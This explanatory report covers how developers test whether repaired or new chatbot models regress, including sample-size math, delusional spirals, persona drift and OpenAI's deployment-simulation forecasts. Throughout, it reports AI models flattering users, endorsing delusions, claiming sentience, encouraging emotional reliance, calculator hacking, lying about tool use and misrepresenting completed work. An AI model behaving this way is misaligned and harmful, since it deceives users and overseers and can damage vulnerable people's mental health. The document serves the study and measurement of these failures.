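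Pioneer Agent evaluates each repaired model on two sets. The failure set contains all the logged failures, and the regression set is a sample of cases the old model handled correctly, chosen to cover its strengths. By default, the repaired model must score at least 0.96 on the failure set and may fail no more than two regression cases. It must also pass the failure set from the preceding version, so that the new repair does not undo the last one.

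A trial with a spam filter shows why the second set is necessary. When the system added examples of spam to the training data, the filter caught more spam but also began to block legitimate messages. The regression check detected this, and the system added legitimate messages that looked like spam. In another trial, on sorting customers' requests into 30 categories, a second round of training lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system returned to the first version.

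Atreja and colleagues were testing their own company's product, mostly on artificial logs. Their system trains on corrected versions of the logged failures, and the failure set contains all of those failures, so a model could score well on it by memorising them. A developer should avoid this overlap, as the researchers did in their main benchmark by keeping 30% of the logs for testing.

The limit of two errors suits a classifier, which normally gives the same label each time, but it would not work for a chat model. Suppose the regression set has 200 conversations and the model has a 2% chance of failing on each. Even if the repair left that chance unchanged, the model would fail on more than two conversations in about three out of four runs. The developer has to compare failure rates before and after the repair instead.

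### How many samples the test needs

A standard calculation gives the number of samples needed to compare two rates. The developer first chooses how often to tolerate each kind of mistake. A common choice is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the models are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if the difference is as large as the developer assumed, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The number of samples per model is then approximately

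n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution.

Suppose the old model flatters in 2% of replies to selected hard prompts and the new one in 1%. The part in square brackets is 0.0295. Dividing by 0.01² gives 295, and multiplying by about 7.85 gives roughly 2,300 samples per model. Suppose the developer tests on representative traffic instead, where the rate falls from 40 to 20 per 100,000. The same calculation gives about 118,000 samples per model, roughly 50 times as many.

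In both examples the rate halves, and the developer would expect about 47 failures from the old model and 23 from the new one. Detecting a halving takes about that many failures, whatever the inputs. Selecting hard prompts saves money because the developer doesn't have to generate and grade more than 100,000 replies in which nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI's figures for hateful content show a similar reduction in the sample size needed. Williams and colleagues list the failure rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on Challenging Prompts beside their rates in real use, and the formula gives the sample size for each rate.

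| Inputs | Earlier model | Later model | Samples needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts (invented example) | 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| Representative traffic (invented example) | 40 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | about 118,000 |
| Challenging Prompts, hateful content | 2.1% | 5.7% | about 450 |
| ChatGPT traffic, hateful content | 17.8 per 100,000 | 39.0 per 100,000 | about 99,000 |

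Testing on hard prompts does not show the developer how often a failure happens in real use, and there is no fixed ratio for converting one rate into the other. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.2 produced disallowed violent content 9.1% of the time and disallowed sexual content 3.9% of the time. In real use the rates were 11.4 and 88.7 per 100,000, which makes the sexual content nearly eight times as common, so a developer who used the hard prompts to decide which problem affected more users would have chosen the wrong one.

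The formula also assumes that every sample is independent. Running 230 prompts ten times each gives 2,300 replies but less information than 2,300 different prompts would, because some prompts nearly always cause the failure and others almost never do. Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern when they repeated Bloom's scenarios. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.2, the 2,300 replies estimate a model's failure rate about as precisely as 2,300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 820, independent replies would. Giving both models the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision when comparing them, since prompts that often make one model fail tend to do the same to the other.

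### Setting a threshold and freezing the test

The developer should choose the pass threshold before seeing the new model's results. Commey treats published thresholds as starting points that should be adjusted for risk, the amount of traffic and the failures seen in practice. Pioneer Agent may lower its own target of 0.96 if it decides that more training won't fix the remaining failures. That is reasonable while searching for a repair, but it would be a bad rule for a release decision, because whoever built the repair could also decide that it was good enough.

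Random variation makes even a simple threshold hard to set. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of the hard prompts and the developer runs 2,300 samples on each model. A cautious rule would block the new model unless the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates ruled out a rise of one percentage point or more, but it would also block about a third of new models that were as good as the old one. A lenient rule would block the new model only if the interval showed that it was worse, and would let through about two in five models whose failure rate had risen to 3%. More samples would reduce both errors. Without them, the developer has to decide which error would do more harm, and a cautious rule is easier to justify for a failure such as encouraging someone to stop taking medication.

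The last step is to freeze a version of the test, including the inputs, the system prompt, any stored tool results, the sampling settings, the grader's model and instructions, and the threshold. The grader is easy to overlook. OpenAI changed some of its graders after publishing the GPT-5 system card, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the Challenging Prompts before comparing them with later models' scores. If they had used the published scores, they could have mistaken the effect of a grader change for a difference between the models.

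A frozen test will still need revision, because people will find wrong labels and users will report new kinds of flattery. Each revision should have a new version number, and the developer should run the current model on both the old and new versions of the test. Because the model is the same, any change in score comes from the test, and the developer can account for it when evaluating the next model.

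## Can failures that build up over a long conversation be rebuilt?

When a developer gives a new model a conversation prefix, the prefix contains the old model's replies and user messages shaped by those replies. This hardly matters if the user asked one question. But suppose the woman with the candle shop exchanged 60 messages with the chatbot in an evening. After it praised her plan, she mentioned leaving her job, and when it called that brave, she asked for help with a resignation letter. A franker model might have changed her mind in its second reply, and most of the conversation would not have happened.

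Several kinds of failure build up over a long conversation. A model may agree more and more readily as the user becomes more confident. In persona drift, the model moves away from its intended character, perhaps from helpful assistant to devoted companion. In what researchers call a delusional spiral, the user and the model keep reinforcing a false belief, such as that the model has become conscious.

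*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had about 14 messages, but the mean was about 82 because some were very long. A language model labelled the messages for 28 behaviours and agreed with human labellers nearly as well as they agreed with one another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. These correlations are consistent with a feedback loop but don't show which side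 drives it, since a user who is already attached to the chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer.

A spiral can also carry over from one session to the next. A product's memory feature can cause this, but some of the users carried it over themselves. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into multiple conversations and kept revising it. Others devised coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. A test that starts with an empty memory leaves out these messages too.

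### Three designs and the questions they answer

The simplest design is a replay, in which the new model writes one reply to a recorded conversation prefix. This shows what the new model would say next if it took over at that point. The user's messages can all come from a real person, but nobody responds to the new reply.

In a mid-conversation start, the new model takes over a recorded conversation that has already gone wrong and continues it for several exchanges, usually with a simulated user. This tests whether the model can correct the problem or will make it worse, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong in the first place.

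In a full simulation, the new model talks to a simulated user from the first message, and its own replies shape the rest of the conversation. This estimates how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user's reactions match those of a real person.

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. Suppose a chatbot's chance of flattering the user depends only on whether its previous reply flattered her. Call the chance a after a frank reply and b after a flattering one. Late in a long conversation, the share of flattering replies settles at

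x = a / (1 + a − b)

The old model flatters in 2% of replies that follow a non-flattering reply (a) and 92% of replies that follow a flattering one (b), so in the long run it flatters in 20% of its replies (x). For the new model, a is 1% and b is 84%, so x is 5.9%. A replay takes its histories from the old model, and in 20% of those the previous reply was flattering. In the replay, the new model therefore flatters in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 84%, or 17.6%, of its replies.

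| Design | Reply that the developer grades | Old model flatters | New model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The next reply, late in the old model's conversations | 20% | 17.6% |
| Mid-conversation start | The fifth reply after a flattering one | 67% | 43% |
| Full simulation | A late reply in the model's own conversation | 20% | 5.9% |

Flattery would fall by about 70% once the new model took part in its own conversations, but the developer would conclude from the replay that it had fallen by only about an eighth. A replay would also understate the damage if the new model were worse than the old one. If the previous reply made no difference, so that a equalled b, a replay and a full simulation would give the same rate. Replays therefore suit faults that a single message can provoke.

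### Replaying the conversations of harmed users

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a replay test from the same collection of logs. They selected 589 excerpts from 18 people's conversations, each up to 20 messages long, in which the chatbot had behaved in one of 16 ways linked to delusional spirals. At each user message, the model under test received the conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers graded the reply and discarded it, then returned to the original transcript for the next message.

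All the models did better than the original chatbots on four of the five categories of behaviour, although some discouraged self-harm and violence less often. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of the graded replies, compared with about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning and 86.2% for the original chatbots. Newer or larger models were not consistently better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond 27.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

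The comparison with the original replies exaggerates the progress. About 64% of those replies came from GPT-4o, yet when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, its rate of delusional behaviour was only 50.3%. Some of this drop comes from selection, because they had chosen the excerpts for their bad replies. The rerun also lacked the original system prompts and any memory of earlier conversations, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. We can't tell from the two GPT-4o figures how much each cause contributed. The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4, and the fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large.

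Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even after they controlled for earlier bad replies that the model might imitate, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and affectionate behaviour by about 6, with no clear effect on sycophancy. A 20-message excerpt therefore probably understates some of the risk. The researchers kept the excerpts short because people had to check each one and remove personal details, which was not feasible for the longer histories.

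A replay can also be too harsh a test. A model that would have calmed the user in the first few messages still has to answer at message 200, after another chatbot has spent hours encouraging her. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some models might never reach such a point in their own conversations. They did not let any model continue beyond one reply, so their results don't show which models could have recovered.

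### Measuring drift inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings can also track drift in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A trait can correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving the activations along it strengthens or weakens the trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extracted such directions from descriptions of traits, including sycophancy. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study used them to monitor and steer a model's character and to detect changes after further training. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic worked on both studies.

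Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents the assistant character as a whole. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get the assistant axis. To measure drift, they projected the activations for each new reply onto this axis. A lower value means the model has moved further from its assistant character.

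They then simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they wrote five user personas with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

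The content of the latest user message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The analysis pooled coding and therapy conversations, so some of the explained variation may reflect the subject of the conversation. The latest message also depends on the model's earlier replies, since a user who writes "you're the only one who understands me" has usually had some encouragement.

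Drift made harmful replies more likely but did not guarantee them. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model one of many roles in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the model had moved from its assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, though the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The angel and demon roles moved the model about equally far from that character, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon.

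A model can also drift back to its normal behavior. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading information, and at first it consistently gave unethical advice. After enough requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to the assistant's normal range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. This is close to starting a test mid-conversation, although the bad beginning came from a deliberate instruction, not a recorded spiral.

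To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen point on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 5 or more, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

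Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers measured that reduction on the same 1,100 prompts they used to choose the settings, all of which told the model to adopt a harmful persona. For long conversations, they give only a few case studies. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and said that family members were worried. Without the cap, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, Qwen answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. The researchers replayed the same user messages both times, so the user's messages escalated regardless of Qwen's replies. The case studies therefore show that capping can change how the model responds in such a conversation, but not whether a real user would have calmed down.

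*AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a different remedy, which adjusts the chatbot's replies based on a running score of the user's delusion-related language. The paper reports that this considerably reduced the growth of such language over a conversation. A developer could try it without access to activations, if the score is accurate.

### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

Researchers can simulate spirals with few resources, as Gupta and colleagues did with Bloom. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows models as a user's condition develops, including delusions about the AI itself, and argues that single-prompt tests cannot detect cumulative deterioration. But simulated conversations are useful only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like a person.

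Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They took 1,000 real conversations in which people had worked on a single task with a chatbot for at least four turns, summarised each task, and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt it with GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when it played a user with a detailed background, while UserLM, a model trained to imitate users, wrote only 90. Simulated users generally revealed more about themselves than real users did, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback.

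*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. Both groups followed the same instructions and dealt with the same airline or shop assistant. The researchers scored the simulators' similarity to people out of 100, based on conversational behaviour, task success and ratings of the assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers gave all their details at the start and were too cooperative. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to try something else without objecting. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

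Simulated users who behave unrealistically can still give a fairly accurate result on a simple measure. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, not far above the 8.1 points between different groups of people. This gives some support to *SimulatorArena* (2025), which concluded that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Its simulators had varied user profiles, which may help. However, Zhou and colleagues found that simulators generally made assistants look more successful than they were with real people.

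These results don't transfer directly to delusional spirals, because the customers in the experiment were acting and most of the tasks in both comparisons were practical. A simulated user who is too cooperative may accept the chatbot's first doubt about her theory and change the subject, whereas a deluded person might argue for hours. The test would then make the chatbot look safer than it is. Bloom's simulated user has the opposite bias, because it tries to draw out the failure. A developer with logs from an old model can check for both biases by first running the simulated user with that model. If the simulated conversations are much shorter than the real ones, or turn into spirals much more or less often, the simulation is a poor guide to the new model.

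### Why extra turns may not improve a forecast

Deployment simulation, OpenAI's forecasting method, uses replay to simulate a single reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They do not describe the design or results of those experiments, so it is unclear how many turns they simulated or which failures they examined. OpenAI later listed the single reply as a limitation and said that simulating more turns might be an important future improvement.

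The finding is still plausible for average rates, because OpenAI was replacing one GPT-5 model with the next, and similar models produce similar histories. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to histories from GPT-5.2 with its replies to its own histories, and failure rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Many of the failures they tracked, such as hateful content or lying about a tool, can also occur in response to a single request. For these failures, a and b in the earlier example would be nearly equal, and extra turns would add little. An unrealistic simulated user could even make the forecast worse.

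The assistant-axis results suggest the same thing. If the user's latest message largely determines how far a model has drifted, a replay captures much of that drift, because it includes the message. But a replay can't show whether the new model would have led the user to write such a message.

Average rates can also hide a change in the number of spirals. Suppose a million conversations produce 5 million replies, and 30 in every 100,000 encourage unhealthy attachment in otherwise ordinary conversations. One more conversation becomes a spiral with 200 such replies, which adds 4 per 100,000. If a new model causes two such spirals instead of one, the total rate rises from 34 to 38 per 100,000, or about 12%. OpenAI says its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so this increase would fall within the usual error even though twice as many people would be in a spiral. Counting replies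 also cannot distinguish one person who received 200 bad replies from 200 people who received one each. Even in the logs of harmed users, people expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in only 69 of more than 391,000 messages.

OpenAI's forecasts included emotional reliance, a failure that may well build up over time. Williams and colleagues predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly below the previous model's rate of 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. Not simulating several turns may have contributed to the error, though the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and ChatGPT. OpenAI could check whether the missing turns mattered by simulating them for this category alone and comparing the new forecast with the actual rate.

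To forecast spirals, a developer should count affected conversations or users and test many more long conversations than a random sample of users would provide. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures in general, which is to sample risky cases more heavily and then correct the estimate for their overrepresentation. The developer would still need a realistic simulated user to carry the long conversations forward.

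## How well do the rebuilt tests predict behaviour after release?

A developer has to release the model and count the failures to find out how well an offline test predicts behaviour. OpenAI's early comparisons were rough. With GPT-5, sycophancy fell by similar amounts offline and in live use. The October 2025 update for sensitive conversations reduced unacceptable replies on the offline tests by about 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for mental health, but OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% to 80% in ChatGPT traffic, depending on the subject.

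The offline tests correctly predicted the direction of change each time. The tests for sensitive conversations overstated the improvement, as tests built from earlier models' failures tend to. The direction was easy to predict because OpenAI had trained the models to behave better in these situations. It is harder to predict which of many other failures will become more common by accident.

In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure, compared the forecasts with the rates after release, and checked whether Challenging Prompts would have predicted those rates as well. This is the most detailed published comparison, but OpenAI ran it on its own models, with private conversations that outsiders cannot examine.

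### How the study worked

Deployment simulation has five steps. For the replacement of GPT-5.2 by GPT-5.4, they were:

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and keeps the conversation prefix that ends with each one.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each of these prefixes, in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
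4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, freezes the grader's instructions for each kind and counts the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the two rates.

The forecast is therefore the average of GPT-5.4's failure probability p(h) over prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, while the real rate is the average over prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations.

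Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their slower "Thinking" versions. The team used these to make forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after those models had come out.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate, unsafe advice about self-harm and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine, which OpenAI groups under misalignment and evaluation awareness, include inventing a tool's results and claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for these nine categories it also read the model's private reasoning. Because the same graders labelled the simulated and the real replies, the study can show whether the simulation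 reproduces the labels given to real traffic, but not whether those labels are correct. If the graders miss some kinds of failure, both rates would be affected.

The researchers measured the gap between a forecast and a real rate by dividing the larger by the smaller:

symmetric multiplicative error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the real rate is 40 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 20 and 80 are both off by a factor of 2. Measuring error as a ratio suits rare failures, because mistaking a rate of 2 for 20 is worse than mistaking 200 for 218. A rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the rate for K failures in N replies was calculated as (K + ½)/(N + 1). No failures in 200,000 replies then counts as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

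The study compared its forecasting method with two simpler baselines. One assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one did, which requires no simulation. The other uses Challenging Prompts, the closest thing in the study to a test built from past failures. The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's content policies, and OpenAI runs the model without the product's other safeguards. The comparison covers only nine of the 20 categories, all nine of which involve harmful content.

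### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

For each new model, Williams and colleagues forecast whether each kind of failure would become more or less common. They compared the old and new models' failure rates in simulation and, separately, on Challenging Prompts. Nine categories and three releases gave 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
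|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

When the real rate changed little, neither method did much better than chance. This is tolerable because a small change may be noise and will seldom affect the decision to release a model. When the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, simulation was right in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts do not cover, simulation was right for 84% of large changes.

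The simulation's lead of 12 correct forecasts to 7 comes from only two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so the comparison was a tie in all three releases, and the study counts a tie as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 forecasts and Challenging Prompts in 7. Violent wrongdoing accounts for the rest of the difference. It twice became less common in real use while the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose, first from 1.8% to 4.1% and later from 2.1% to 2.9%.

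It is fair to count the ties against Challenging Prompts, because a developer who relied on them would have had no warning when extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the ties show that this set was too easy, not that hard prompts are useless for forecasting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.925 on extremism, after the three models before it had all scored 1.000. Estimates of the real rates are also uncertain at such low levels. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain only about four cases at GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000, and about two at GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8.

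Among the large changes, simulation predicted the wrong direction only for sexual content. The real rate rose from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2, but the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. Failures on Challenging Prompts also fell, so OpenAI would have expected an improvement with either method.

With 13 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 67–99% for simulation and 29–77% for Challenging Prompts. They should be even wider, because the same categories recur from one release to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists 92% in its key points as the method's success rate in predicting error trends, but doesn't mention there that the figure covers only large changes in nine categories.

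### Did simulation beat simpler forecasts?

A developer may also need the rate itself to judge how many users a failure will affect. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they sound because some failures are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty more than 100 times as often as it stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Any forecast that roughly preserves this order will correlate strongly with the real rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

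The formal test gave the same answer. Before seeing the real rates, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis, called H1, that simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the real result of K failures in N replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

This measure heavily penalises a forecast that treats a failure as nearly impossible when the failure then happens often. The researchers averaged the difference in loss across the 20 categories. They then tried every possible way of reversing the signs of the 20 differences to calculate how often chance alone would favour simulation at least as much. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the result doesn't support H1.

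Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rates hard to beat as predictions, and that their simulation had a constant bias. Simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This split makes simulation look better than it is, because the researchers chose the first group by how much the rate changed, so reusing the old rate had to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there. Developers also don't know before a release which categories will fall into that group.

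The average also depends heavily on a few common failures. Simulation did badly on fabricated facts. It forecast 127.2 per 100,000, while GPT-5.2's rate was 267.7 and GPT-5.4's was 322.3. It did very well on lying about tools, forecasting 198.2 when GPT-5.2's rate was 65.0 and GPT-5.4's was 206.8. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured simulation. The test of H1 therefore didn't show an advantage for simulation, but 20 categories from one release are too few to rule one out.

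The second hypothesis, H2, was that simulation would beat Challenging Prompts. A failure rate on hard prompts is not a forecast of real use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it. For each category they fitted a line,

log q = α log x + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and q is its rate in real use. They had three points for each line, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then used GPT-5.4's score to estimate its real rate.

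Three points are very few for such a fit, as sexual content shows. The three models failed 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, and their real rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The model with the highest failure rate on the prompts had the lowest real rate, so the fitted α is negative (about −0.96). GPT-5.4 then failed 6.7% of the prompts. This worse result correctly suggested that the real rate would rise, but the fitted line forecast a fall to 53.9. The real rate rose to 110.2, compared with the simulation's forecast of 92.1. H2 therefore tests Challenging Prompts together with a fragile conversion, and a better conversion might have made them more competitive.

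Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. They then found that they had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates incorrectly and had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured simulation.

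| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat GPT-5.2's rates | p-value (H1) | Categories where simulation beat Challenging Prompts | p-value (H2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, real rates not yet seen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final p-value for H2 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the researchers warn that this does not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened their case. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, which is true, but it doesn't mention that the team revised them after the release.

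The 6 March forecasts are the fairest guide to what simulation could have contributed to the decision to release GPT-5.4, because the improved forecasts did not yet exist. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either baseline. The April forecasts are better evidence about the improved method, if the team's account of when it first saw the real rates is accurate.

### Two failures that became more common

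The averages hide some serious errors. The table gives four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of reusing the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
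| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched the web. A user who asked the model to check a figure might believe it had looked the figure up when it had only done a calculation. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

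By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew about calculator hacking, had written a grader for it and had measured its rate in two earlier models. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was still too low by a factor of 21. The forecast implied that the rate had fallen by about 85%, to roughly one reply in 59,000, but it had more than tripled, to about one in 2,800. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and ChatGPT, and accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

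The forecast for emotional reliance was closer, but it also got the direction of change wrong. The study gives no Challenging Prompts estimate for this category, so we can't tell whether a set of known hard cases would have given a warning. OpenAI had such a set by October 2025 and could compare GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's scores on it with the real rates.

Seven of the 20 failures became at least about 1.5 times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had investigated every category where the forecast was at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's real rate, it would have investigated only lying about tools. The forecasts for calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health (replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs) were below GPT-5.2's real rates.

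A developer can estimate the change between models better by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of its real one. If the simulation makes both models look less hateful than they are, the bias partly cancels. The simulated rate for hate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, an increase of about 75%, which would have triggered an investigation. Compared with GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.8, the same forecast was an increase of only 41%. The real rate more than doubled. Comparing simulated rates doesn't help when the simulation distorts the two models' behaviour by different amounts.

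### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Researchers outside OpenAI do not have its conversations, but they can download WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, graded the new replies and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

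Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If a failure really occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 12 or 73, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 17 or 53. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

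*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. The most encouraging result is that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in ChatGPT. People wrote those prompts while talking to much older models, so old prompts can reveal a fault specific to a new model.

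WildChat is a much poorer guide to failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll consider six categories most relevant to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so it may come from a different calculation. The weakness matters either way, because four of the six were the most common failures the main study recorded for GPT-5.4.

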